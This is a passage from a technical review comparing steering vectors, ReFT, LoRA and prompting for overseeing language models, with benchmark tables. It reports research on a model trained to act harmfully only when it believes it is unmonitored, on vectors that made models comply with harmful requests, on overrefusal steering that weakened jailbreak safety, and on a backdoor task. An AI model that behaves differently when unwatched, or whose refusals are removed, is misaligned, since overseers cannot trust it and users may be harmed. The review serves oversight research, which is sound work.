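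Another predictor of steering success needs no training. Billa (*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, 2026) multiplies the activations at each layer by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. Each layer is then scored on how well a concept can be decoded this way. Across 24 concept families and five models, the highest score over all layers had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with steering success.

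An overseer could use these measures to reject a vector before relying on it, but improving the vector is harder. Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet all seven gave similar results on average, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29 to 43 per cent of inputs.

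### What more data can fix

A simplified calculation shows why these failures persist. Let δ(x) be the change in activation that input x needs, let δ̄ be its average over inputs, and let V be the average squared distance between δ(x) and δ̄. Suppose that the difference within each training pair is exactly the change that its input needs, and that v is the average of n such differences. For a new input from the same source,

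average squared distance between δ(x) and v = V + V/n

V is the squared bias and V/n is the variance. With Braun's 250 pairs, variance accounts for only 0.4 per cent of the total.

Braun's measurements fit this account. A typical difference was about twice as long as v in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged. If the ratio of the lengths is M, a vector computed from n pairs should have a cosine similarity of about

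1/√(1 + (M² − 1)/n)

with the vector from unlimited data. For 100 pairs this gives 0.99 when M = 2 and 0.93 when M = 4. Braun found that vectors from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 to vectors from 500 pairs on most datasets. Even a vector that steers badly is therefore fairly well estimated. Braun concludes that the constant shift is often too restricted a method, and that some behaviours need a more flexible one.

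The calculation probably exaggerates the bias, since the differences within training pairs also vary in ways that have no effect on behaviour. It is still useful for thinking about a change of setting. If the new inputs need an average change of δ̄′, with a spread of V′ around it, the error becomes

V′ + ‖δ̄′ − δ̄‖² + V/n

Collecting more replies about essays reduces only V/n. Replies from conversations about diets would let the overseer estimate δ̄′ and remove most of the gap between the two averages. More data can't remove V′ as long as the vector is the same for every input. An edit that depends on the activation, such as ReFT, could reduce V′ but would usually have more variance.

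In the regression examples with 20 cases, by contrast, variance was the main source of error. Three hundred replies are plenty for averaging, though few for a method with thousands of free weights, so an overseer who already has them gains little from a steering vector's low variance.

### Vectors fitted to a single example

Variance matters far more when a steering vector is fitted to only one example. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* uses gradient descent to find a vector that makes one response more or less probable. This method could be useful when a model misbehaves so rarely that nobody can collect pairs of good and bad replies.

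One test used a model that other researchers had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. Each vector was trained on a single prompt on which the model behaved well, but the best one could steer the model in both directions. Adding it made the model choose the harmful action in 93.4 per cent of the cases where it had behaved well, and subtracting it made the model choose the harmless action in 83.4 per cent of the cases where it had behaved badly.

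Results depended heavily on the choice of example. In a second test, 24 vectors were fitted to make Gemma-2-2B-it comply with harmful requests. The best succeeded on 96.9 per cent of requests, but only three succeeded on more than 70 per cent. The figures for the best vectors overstate what a typical example would give, because those vectors were chosen using the same test results.

A few extra examples may solve much of this problem. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researcher fitted one vector and checked it on a few validation prompts. The vector then succeeded on 93.1 per cent of requests in the test. Bas and Novak also found that larger training sets allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed. Both results are consistent with variance falling quickly as the first examples are added.

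### Other tasks and other models

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested steering vectors for 36 writing traits on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, tuning the layer and strength for each trait. Bullet points, a formal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce, and rhyme, screenplay format and the style of a tweet were among the hardest. Rhyme may have done badly because it matters mainly at the ends of lines, while the vector pushes every token in the same way.

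The researchers had computed the vectors from answers to short general questions. When they applied these vectors to summaries and emails, many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries. Organising text under headers and addressing the reader as "you" transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. Some of the change may come from the measurements, because the two settings used different judges and rating scales. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent.

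It is hard to predict which traits will steer well. Subbiah and colleagues successfully steered some simple formatting, but in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* surface features such as emojis and capital letters had the lowest success rates, at 7 to 15 per cent. Conversational behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question, reached 13 to 30 per cent. These rates are averages over many steering strengths, including some that were far too weak or too strong.

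Further training can also make steering fail. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* (Liu and Sreedhar) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has the same architecture but was trained to reason at length before answering. Liu and Sreedhar steered both models along the direction of a linear probe for cognitive biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging its probability. In the Instruct model, changing the steering coefficient α from 5 to −5 raised the share of biased answers steadily from 31 to 69 per cent, without any incoherent replies. In the reasoning model, the share changed by at most 5 percentage points, with no steady trend.

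A linear probe could still detect the bias in the reasoning model's activations, but steering along the probe's direction did not work. More examples would probably not have helped. Steering may have failed because a long chain of reasoning gives the model many chances to recover from a constant push, but the experiment did not test this. Liu and Sreedhar do not rule out that steering could work with a better-calibrated strength, at several layers or with a nonlinear edit.

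Steering can also influence written reasoning. Nguyen and Cox (*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, 2026) gave three models questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer. Models often follow such hints without mentioning them. Steering made this unmentioned use less common but left the overall use of hints about the same, which suggests that it changed what the models disclosed and did not simply draw their attention to the hint.

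### Side effects that appear only under shift

A steering vector can change the intended behaviour on new inputs and still make the model's other behaviour worse. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering to reduce overrefusal, which is when a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How do I make a realistic prop knife for a play?" The steered model should still refuse harmful requests, including those that use a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training).

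The training set had 256 examples, and its positive examples included refusals of harmful requests so that the vector would preserve those refusals. The table shows the results for difference-in-means before and after steering. Compliance is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. Safety is 1 minus a classifier's harmfulness score for the replies to harmful requests.

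| Model | Compliance | Safety, plain requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen, 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama, 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma, 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Steering lowered safety by 0.15 to 0.28 on jailbreaks, though it looked fairly safe on plain harmful requests. Four other methods, including a rank-1 version of ReFT, also lowered safety in all four models, so the problem is not specific to averaging.

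Training on plain harmful requests constrained the vector only on similar inputs. Adding jailbreaks to the training data might protect against similar jailbreaks, but Goyal and Daumé did not test this, and attackers can invent new ones. An overseer who steers against sycophancy should likewise check related behaviour, such as whether the model still agrees with users who are right, in conversations unlike the training examples.

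### Better layers, strengths and training

The choice of layer can determine whether steering works, but it does not explain the earlier failures. Researchers often steer at a middle layer by default. Billa found that this had no effect in two small models, while steering at the layer his measure recommended redirected the models' completions. But when Tan and colleagues repeated their search over layers for the datasets where steering worked worst, the best layer was almost always the one they had already used.

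Steering success also depends on strength, first rising and then falling as α grows. In Bas and Novak's tests, steered replies had an average coherence score of 49 out of 100, compared with about 88 for prompting, although the steering average includes strengths that were too high. The best strength differs between concepts and, to a lesser degree, between prompts. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* trained a classifier to predict from the activations of the first few tokens whether steering would be too weak, successful or too strong. For difference-in-means vectors, its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 0.80 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones. The classifier found strengths nearly as good as those from a full search, using a fraction of the computation.

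Choosing α for each input would help only if some strength works. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, describes an attempt to steer Gemma 3 models into misidentifying a bird. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. The test had very few questions, and the author suspects that false facts are unusually hard to instil. Commenters recommended steering at several layers and using more sophisticated methods.

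Better training can make a vector useful on tasks it wasn't trained for. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) trained a vector on mathematics and applied it to programming problems. In four models, the share of problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose by 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points. These modest gains show that a fixed vector can transfer between tasks that benefit from a similar change.

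### Steering only when a condition is met

The most direct answer to variation between inputs is to stop treating them all alike. A simple conditional method replaces the activation h with

h + αv if w·h + b > 0

and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Here w and b belong to a linear probe that recognises the inputs on which the vector should act. With d = 4,096, the probe and the vector together have 8,193 parameters, still far fewer than most LoRAs. In the invented example, a perfect probe would leave alone the four questions that vector B pushes backwards, and the average chance of an honest answer at α = 1 would be 73 per cent instead of 64.

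Bas and Novak cite Conditional Activation Steering, which makes the intervention depend on the context, and Adaptive Activation Steering, which varies the intervention's strength from input to input. Other methods adjust the steering during a reply. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes ReBalance, which changes the steering as a model reasons to keep it from thinking too much or too little.

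The reliability of conditional steering also depends on the probe that decides when to apply the vector. If the probe misses a sycophantic reply about a divorce settlement, the model will give that reply unsteered. If the probe flags an honest reply, the vector may make it worse. A condition could also switch off overrefusal steering whenever a prompt contains a jailbreak, but the probe would have to recognise jailbreaks that attackers wrote after it was trained.

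## How do steering vectors, representation fine-tuning and LoRA compare when tested together?

In direct comparisons, difference-in-means detects concepts as well as any other method but steers much worse than prompting, ReFT or LoRA. Vectors of the same size can do about as well as LoRA when they are trained carefully with gradient descent, so size is not the main reason for the gap. Nearly all of these comparisons use test data that resemble the training data, so they provide little evidence about which method an overseer should trust in unfamiliar conversations.

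### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. It used two layers of each model and sampled 500 concepts for each layer. A concept could be anything with a short description, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Each concept had 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the 72 positive examples by working the concept into replies to ordinary instructions. The 72 negative examples were the Gemma model's own replies to other instructions. The detection test used about 72 new examples per concept. Some were deliberately hard because they used a word related to the concept in a different sense. For the Golden Gate Bridge, such an example might be a passage about a dental bridge.

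In the steering test, the model answered ten instructions per concept from Alpaca-Eval, a standard collection of user requests. A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for concept (c), instruction (i) and fluency (f), and the overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

For example, a reply rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. The researchers tried 14 strengths for the steering vectors, picked the one that scored best on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

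The table gives averages over the four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which Wu and colleagues ran only on Gemma-2-2B and only for 20 concepts.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Low-rank ReFT | | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | | 0.676 |
| LoRA | | 0.615 |
| Rank-1 ReFT | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
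| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.912 | 0.026 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations. Researchers then work out what each direction represents.

The three best detectors did not differ significantly. Their high scores partly reflect an easy test, since a logistic regression on word counts, which does not use the activations, reached 0.914. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1 per cent of the examples contained the concept, the ranking of the detectors changed little.

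The steering scores are much further apart. If every successful reply scored 1.5 and every other reply 0, low-rank ReFT would succeed about half the time and difference-in-means about one time in six. Prompting improved from 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while LoRA fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.59. Methods with more capacity did not consistently score higher or lower. On Gemma-2-2B, full fine-tuning trains far more parameters than low-rank ReFT or LoRA, but its score fell between theirs.

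### Why a good detector can steer badly

Four methods in the table each add a vector of d numbers at one layer: rank-1 ReFT, difference-in-means, the linear probe and the vector trained at a fixed strength. Their scores range from 0.026 to 0.543, so the number of parameters cannot explain the differences.

AxBench's rank-1 ReFT differs slightly from the low-rank ReFT formula with r = 1. It learns a single vector w, trained both to detect the concept and to make the positive replies more probable. During training, the strength of the edit depends on how strongly w detects the concept in the input. In the steering test, w becomes an ordinary steering vector with one chosen strength per concept. It did more than twice as well as difference-in-means, probably because gradient descent optimized w partly for its effect on replies, whereas difference-in-means averages activations without taking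 that effect into account.

A direction that only correlates with a behaviour can detect it without influencing the reply. A probe's direction has a further disadvantage, which the earlier example with two correlated entries makes concrete. There, sycophancy raises only the first entry, and the best probe is (1, −0.8). Suppose that only the first entry affects the reply. An overseer can raise it by 1 by adding either (1, 0), the difference-in-means vector, or (1, −0.8). The length of each step in standard deviations, allowing for the correlation, is

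√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

This gives 1.67 for difference-in-means and 2.85 for the probe. The two entries normally rise and fall together, so raising one while lowering the other produces an activation that rarely occurs in the model. Later layers may process it badly, and the text may become incoherent.

In AxBench, Wu and colleagues used the training labels to select the sparse-autoencoder direction that best detected each concept. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

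### Better training for the same small vector

Steering vectors have since scored much higher on AxBench. Bao and colleagues trained each vector's direction and strength together, then tried adding the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The table compares their vectors with earlier ones and with the larger methods. It covers one layer of each model, and the Qwen column uses 100 concepts instead of 500.

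| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector trained at a fixed strength | 0.072 | 0.024 | |
| Vector trained at varying strengths | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Direction and strength trained together | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| The same, on four prompt tokens only | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| The same, also trained on contrasting replies | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Low-rank ReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 | |
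| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

On Gemma-2-2B, better training raised the score of a single vector from 0.072 to 0.803. The best vectors beat low-rank ReFT on both Gemma models and beat prompting on two of the three models. But Bao and colleagues copied the ReFT scores from AxBench and did not tune ReFT again, so the comparison with ReFT favours the vectors.

The steered models became worse at other tasks. Qwen2.5-32B normally solved 97 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A prompt asking for the concept lowered this to 93 per cent, and the best four-token vector lowered it to 79 per cent. A vector trained on the same contrasting replies but added to every token lowered it to 7 per cent.

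The mathematics problems also test the methods under distribution shift, because their prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, while the training prompts averaged fewer than 25. Prompting had steering scores of 1.03, 1.33 and 1.47 on the three models. The four-token vectors scored 0.39, 0.58 and 1.08, so they transferred well to the longer prompts only on the largest model. Vectors on every token scored 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. In another test, which added a request to leave the concept out, prompting held up worst and vectors on every token held up best. Bao and colleagues did not include LoRA or ReFT in either test.

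### Vectors, LoRA and weights with the same training

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, trained a vector, a LoRA and a full weight matrix in the same way, which is necessary for testing whether the size of an edit matters. They edited one layer in each of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using three training objectives. The simplest makes the wanted replies more probable. Another, called RePS, also uses unwanted replies to the same prompts. Their own objective, SPLIT, trains on both replies to keep the text fluent and adds a penalty when the wanted reply is not sufficiently more probable than the unwanted one. The table gives the combined score for concept, instruction and fluency, again out of 2.

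| Model | Training | Vector | LoRA | Weight matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Wanted replies only | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Wanted replies only | 1.58 | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RePS | 1.64 | 1.40 | 1.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.43 |

The vector did about as well as the larger edits on Gemma and better on Qwen. SPLIT removed the difference between the vector and LoRA on Qwen. Difference-in-means, which needs no gradient descent, scored 1.06 on Gemma and 1.00 on Qwen. The evidence is thin because it comes from ten AxBench concepts, with 64 training and 8 test examples each.

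Xu and colleagues' scores are not comparable with the original AxBench scores. On the same layer of Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means scored 0.32 in AxBench and 1.06 in their test. They used different test instructions, a different judge and only ten concepts. Even their unsteered model scored 0.50.

### Predictable effects and successful ones

Xu and colleagues also asked how predictably each kind of edit responds to a change in strength. They scaled the edits by a factor α, so that LoRA, for example, became W + αBA. For each question they took a matched pair of answers, one showing the behaviour and one showing its opposite, and measured

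preference = log P(answer with the behaviour) − log P(opposite answer)

At small strengths, preference rose roughly in a straight line. At larger strengths it bent and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues described this with the curve

preference(α) = (aα + c) · D(α) + b

Here a measures how well the edit lines up with the behaviour, and b and c are constants. D(α) lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the edit pushes activations away from those the model normally produces. Utility, which measures the total probability the model gives to the two sensible answers, followed a similar curve without the aα term. It was highest near α = 0 and fell as the edit became stronger in either direction.

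The preference curves fitted every method closely, explaining on average over three datasets 96 to 98 per cent of the variation for vectors, 94 to 98 per cent for LoRA and 98 to 99 per cent for weight matrices. With a separate D for positive and negative strengths, the curve has nine adjustable numbers, which makes a close fit less impressive. Xu and colleagues also fitted curves to test questions, and these explained more than 95 per cent of the variation for most methods. This shows that the same kind of curve describes new questions, but predicting the response to new questions from a curve fitted to old ones would be a harder test.

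A well-fitting curve can help an overseer choose a steering strength, but it doesn't show that any strength will work. On a personality test with two answers per question, the curve explained 97 per cent of the variation for difference-in-means on Gemma, yet the steered model gave the intended answer only 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. A LoRA trained with RePS had the worst fit on that test, at 83 per cent, but gave the intended answer 99 per cent of the time.

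### From multiple choice to open answers

One of the earliest comparisons is also the most favourable to steering vectors when the test data differ from the training data. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same multiple-choice questions they had used to compute their vectors. They then asked open-ended questions and had GPT-4 rate how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour.

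Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions gave high accuracy on 50 held-out questions and also noticeably changed open answers, except for sycophancy. The steering vectors carried over to open answers for all seven behaviours. Adding a vector to a fine-tuned model strengthened the effect in both directions for three of the seven, but adding the refusal vector made the model refuse less.

A difference in the training signal might explain the result. If there are only two possible answers and the model gives the wanted one probability p, fine-tuning on a question pushes the difference between their logits in proportion to 1 − p. A question that the model already answers correctly with 99 per cent probability has almost no effect on fine-tuning, but difference-in-means gives it the same weight as any other question. Fine-tuning can also succeed by changing how the model picks a letter, with little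 effect on how it writes.

The experiment used one model and one fine-tuning recipe, a single pass through the data at a fixed learning rate. Fine-tuning failed on only one behaviour, and a different learning rate might have changed that result. The failure is still relevant to the overseer because it involved sycophancy and a change in the kind of question.

Panickssery and colleagues also compared vectors with system prompts on multiple-choice questions, using the 13-billion-parameter model. Adding the vector increased the behaviour more than the prompt did for four of the seven behaviours, and less for the other three. For sycophancy, the prompt raised the probability of the matching answer from 0.63 to 0.67, while adding the vector lowered it to 0.60, even though the vector was derived from the same kind of question.

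### Steering built from a model's own mistakes

*Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automated the choice of examples. The method gives a model multiple-choice questions and collects the ones the model gets wrong. For those questions, it subtracts the average activation for the model's wrong answers from the average for the correct answers. It then chooses the layer and strength by searching on validation questions.

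Across three models, this method raised accuracy by 10.1 percentage points on ten tests of social bias, by 5.2 on three tests of moral judgement and by 34.8 on two tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. On three tests of science knowledge and legal reasoning, a model trained for long reasoning improved by up to 7.2 points with another version of the method, while the other two models gained little or nothing. A fixed vector may make a model use what it already knows, but it may not be able to supply missing knowledge or carry out several steps of reasoning.

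Cui and Chen also compared steering with fine-tuning on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Steering raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 22 points, while an existing fine-tuned version of the model scored 9 points higher than the original. This is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, because the researchers tuned the layer and strength of their own method but used the fine-tuned model without adjusting it.

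### Letting the strength depend on the context

A fixed vector applies the same push to every input, which is one reason it is unreliable. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed but let the strength vary. Their method, CLAS, replaces h with

h + (c·h + c₀)v

A probe trained on up to 200 labelled prompts supplies v at each layer. Gradient descent then learns the vector c and the number c₀ from ten sample replies. The edit has the same form as rank-1 ReFT, except that its direction comes from the probe rather than the replies.

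Hsu and colleagues compared CLAS with fixed steering, rank-1 ReFT and rank-1 LoRA. The tasks included translation, step-by-step mathematics, positive film reviews and refusing toxic requests, with 50 test prompts each. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten tasks.

| Model | CLAS | LoRA | ReFT | Fixed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4 | 77.9 | 84.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5 | 82.9 | 73.7 | 74.6 |
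| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.3 | 78.8 | 76.8 | 64.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.3 | 62.4 | 65.1 | 52.5 |

CLAS did best on the three larger models, and ReFT did best on the smallest. The table leaves out an eleventh task, which was to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Only CLAS and fixed steering succeeded at it.

The bias-variance argument may explain the results on the larger models. LoRA and ReFT had to learn a direction from ten replies, while CLAS already had one and only had to learn when to apply it. But CLAS also used the 200 labelled prompts, which LoRA and ReFT did not. Hsu and colleagues argue that a label is much cheaper than a written reply. That is a practical advantage for CLAS, but it doesn't show that LoRA would do worse with the same information.

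How much varying the steering strength helped depended on the task. CLAS scored 34 points higher than fixed steering on mathematics and 22 higher on translation, but less than 2 higher on positive reviews and about 5 lower on pompous vocabulary. Fixed steering seems adequate when every part of a reply needs the same change. Another adaptive method, which uses a probe to scale one fixed strength up or down, did about as well as fixed steering on average. Some of CLAS's gain may therefore come from learning a separate strength for every layer.

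A random direction can steer fairly well if gradient descent learns when to apply it. On Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS with random directions averaged 72 per cent over all eleven tasks, compared with 65 per cent for fixed steering along the probe's directions. A direction's success at steering is therefore weak evidence that it represents the intended concept.

The directions that LoRA and ReFT learned were poor detectors. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's directions identified the concepts with an average accuracy of 95 per cent across layers, compared with 72 per cent for LoRA's, 69 for ReFT's and 67 for random ones. A probe or difference-in-means is therefore a better starting point for an overseer who wants one direction for both monitoring and steering, though there is less reason to start there if the only aim is to change behaviour.

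### What makes the comparisons unfair

Contrast pairs may account for some of the success of steering vectors. Suppose activations along some direction have variance κ² between questions and τ² between answers to the same question. With n positive and n negative examples from different questions, the difference between their averages has variance 2(κ² + τ²)/n. If each positive example shares its question with a negative one, the differences between questions cancel and the variance is only 2τ²/n. When κ² is nine times τ², pairing reduces the variance as much as using ten times as many unpaired examples would.

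Larger methods can benefit from pairs too. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, switching from training on wanted replies alone to RePS raised the score by 0.06 to 0.11 for vectors, by 0.08 to 0.13 for LoRA and by 0.18 to 0.29 for weight matrices. A comparison that trains the vector on pairs but LoRA only on wanted replies will therefore underrate LoRA.

In AxBench, the positive and negative examples answered different instructions, and GPT-4o-mini wrote one group while Gemma wrote the other. The difference-in-means vector therefore included any difference in style between the two models, which more examples would not remove. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs, which may partly explain why their vectors looked better.

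The choice of strength can also bias a comparison. AxBench tuned each vector's strength to each concept, using instructions from the same source as the test, but made no such adjustment for LoRA or ReFT. An overseer can scale a LoRA in the same way, as Xu and colleagues' experiments show. Tuning also takes time. On Llama-3.1-8B, Hsu and colleagues needed an average of 65 minutes per task to find one fixed strength, because the model had to write replies at each candidate strength, while training CLAS took about three minutes.

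Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into its rivals, and this can change the results. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, retested the sparse autoencoders that had done badly in AxBench. They used labelled posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange to find out what each direction represents. With directions chosen this way, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but remained below prompting. LoRA and ReFT might also improve with more careful training. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has a built-in advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions. An overseer can still use that advantage unless users can get the model to ignore its instructions.

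The most serious limitation is that the test data closely resemble the training data. AxBench changes the instructions but keeps the same concept and style of request. Hsu and colleagues drew training and test prompts from the same sources, and Cui and Chen split each dataset into training and test questions. None of them tests a shift as large as training a method on essays and then using it when the model gives advice about divorce.

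A survey by Ostermann and colleagues finds few direct comparisons between steering and fine-tuning of any kind. It rates adaptation methods on several criteria, including generalisation to new settings, where LoRA and trained steering methods receive a positive rating and difference-based vectors a mixed one. Ostermann and colleagues based these ratings on separate studies and call them "indicative rather than definitive". They recommend testing all the methods together on new domains and under distribution shift.

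The table below combines the results from this section and the earlier ones. Detection results are AUROCs. Steering results are AxBench scores out of 2 unless the cell gives another measure. An empty cell means none of these studies tested the method that way.

| Method | Data needed | In-distribution result | Out-of-distribution result | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means (detection) | 144 examples | 0.94 | 0.41 on new kinds of lie | Large test on familiar data, one model for lies |
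| Linear probe (detection) | 144 examples | 0.94 | Above 0.91 on high-stakes conversations, 0.47 on new kinds of lie | Good, with several studies under shift |
| LoRA (detection) | About 5,000 examples | 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie | 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds of lie | Fair, but only one rank |
| Prompting (steering) | None | 0.89 | 1.03 to 1.47 on long mathematics prompts | Large test on familiar data, one study under shift |
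| Difference-in-means (steering) | 144 examples, or hundreds of pairs | 0.24 | Carried over to open answers for seven behaviours, but weakened safety against jailbreaks | Large test on familiar data, small tests under shift |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens (steering) | 72 pairs of replies | 0.80 to 1.10 | 0.39 to 1.08 on long mathematics prompts | Three models, one study |
| CLAS (steering) | Ten replies and up to 200 labelled prompts | 58 to 88 per cent accuracy | | Four models, 50 test prompts per task |
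| Rank-1 ReFT (steering) | 144 examples | 0.54 | Weakened safety against jailbreaks | Large test on familiar data, one study under shift |
| Low-rank ReFT (steering) | 72 replies | 0.74 | | Large test, strength not tuned |
| LoRA (steering) | 72 replies | 0.62 | | Large test, strength not tuned |
| Full fine-tuning (steering) | 72 replies, or up to 1,000 questions | 0.68 on the smaller model | Carried over to open answers, except for sycophancy | Weak, with 20 concepts and one recipe under shift |

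## When does LoRA learn no more than a single vector?

LoRA learns little more than a single vector when training mainly strengthens something the model can already do, so it can use far less capacity than its rank allows. The extra capacity matters when the examples teach something new, or when different inputs need different changes that the frozen layers cannot produce from the same change applied to every input.

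### When a change to the weights acts like a vector

For an incoming activation h, LoRA changes a matrix's output from Wh to

(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

where ΔW is the product BA. The added term ΔWh acts as a steering vector if it is nearly the same for every h. Write h̄ for the average activation, so that

ΔWh = ΔWh̄ + ΔW(h − h̄)

The first part is a fixed vector. The second part varies with the input and averages to zero. The fixed vector's share of the average squared length is

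constant share = ‖ΔWh̄‖² / average of ‖ΔWh‖²

Suppose an activation h has two entries and is always either (4.2, 1) or (3.8, −1). One rank-1 update multiplies the first entry of h by 0.5 and adds the result to the second entry of the output. Another does the same with the second entry of h. The table shows what each update adds.

| Activation h | Update that reads the first entry | Update that reads the second entry |
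|---|---|---|
| (4.2, 1) | (0, 2.1) | (0, 0.5) |
| (3.8, −1) | (0, 1.9) | (0, −0.5) |
| Average | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |

The two updates have the same rank and number of parameters, but the constant share is 99.8 per cent for the first and zero for the second. An overseer could replace the first with the vector (0, 2) and lose almost nothing. For the second, the best fixed vector is zero, which amounts to removing the update.

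Even the first update can have a different effect from the steering vector on new data. If the first entry of h fell to 1 in conversations about divorce, the update would add only 0.5, while the steering vector would still add 2.

A whole layer contains several matrices with a nonlinear function between them, so the comparison holds only approximately, for small changes. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derived it for the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, this part computes

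y = W₃[φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h]

where φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Write m for the bracket. Small changes to the three matrices change y by about

ΔW₃m + W₃[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h ⊙ ΔW₁h + φ(W₁h) ⊙ ΔW₂h]

Adding a small vector δ to h instead changes y by about

W₃[φ′(W₁h) ⊙ W₂h ⊙ W₁δ + φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₂δ]

The two brackets match if W₁δ = ΔW₁h and W₂δ = ΔW₂h. The same δ must satisfy both equations, and Adila and Cooper explain in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* that it usually cannot also reproduce the extra term ΔW₃m. Editing the layer's final output avoids these problems because the required edit is the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations. Adila and colleagues used small input-dependent edits at that position and came, on average, within 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04 per cent as many parameters. A fixed vector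 can match such an edit only if the required difference hardly varies with the input.

### Narrow training that generalised widely

Models sometimes use what they learned in fine-tuning to answer questions quite unlike the training examples, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) studied four such tasks on Gemma 3 12B.

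| Task | Training examples | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Choices between two options, always the risky one or always the safe one | Does the model describe itself as risky or cautious? |
| Backdoor | Risky choices if the prompt contains a trigger, safe ones otherwise | Does the model report that it has a backdoor? |
| Locations | Distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities | Can the model name the city and answer questions about it? |
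| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | Can the model describe the function in words and code? |

The LoRAs had rank 64, so each could add vectors in 64 independent directions. To find out how many directions a one-layer LoRA used, Wang and colleagues recorded ΔWh for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of these 40 vectors. On the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all the similarities were close to 1 or −1.

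This test shows that the LoRA used one direction, but not that it added a constant vector. Cosine similarity does not depend on length, and Wang and colleagues ignored its sign, so any rank-1 LoRA would pass. That includes the second update in the two-dimensional example, whose constant share is zero.

Replacing the LoRA with a fixed vector is a better test. Vectors extracted from the LoRAs produced the same kind of generalisation as the LoRAs on the functions task, but less reliably. Vectors trained from scratch did as well as or better than the LoRAs on all three tasks without a backdoor. However, the researchers chose where to add these vectors, and in the locations and functions tasks they added them only to the tokens of the made-up name, so training did not have to determine when the vector should apply.

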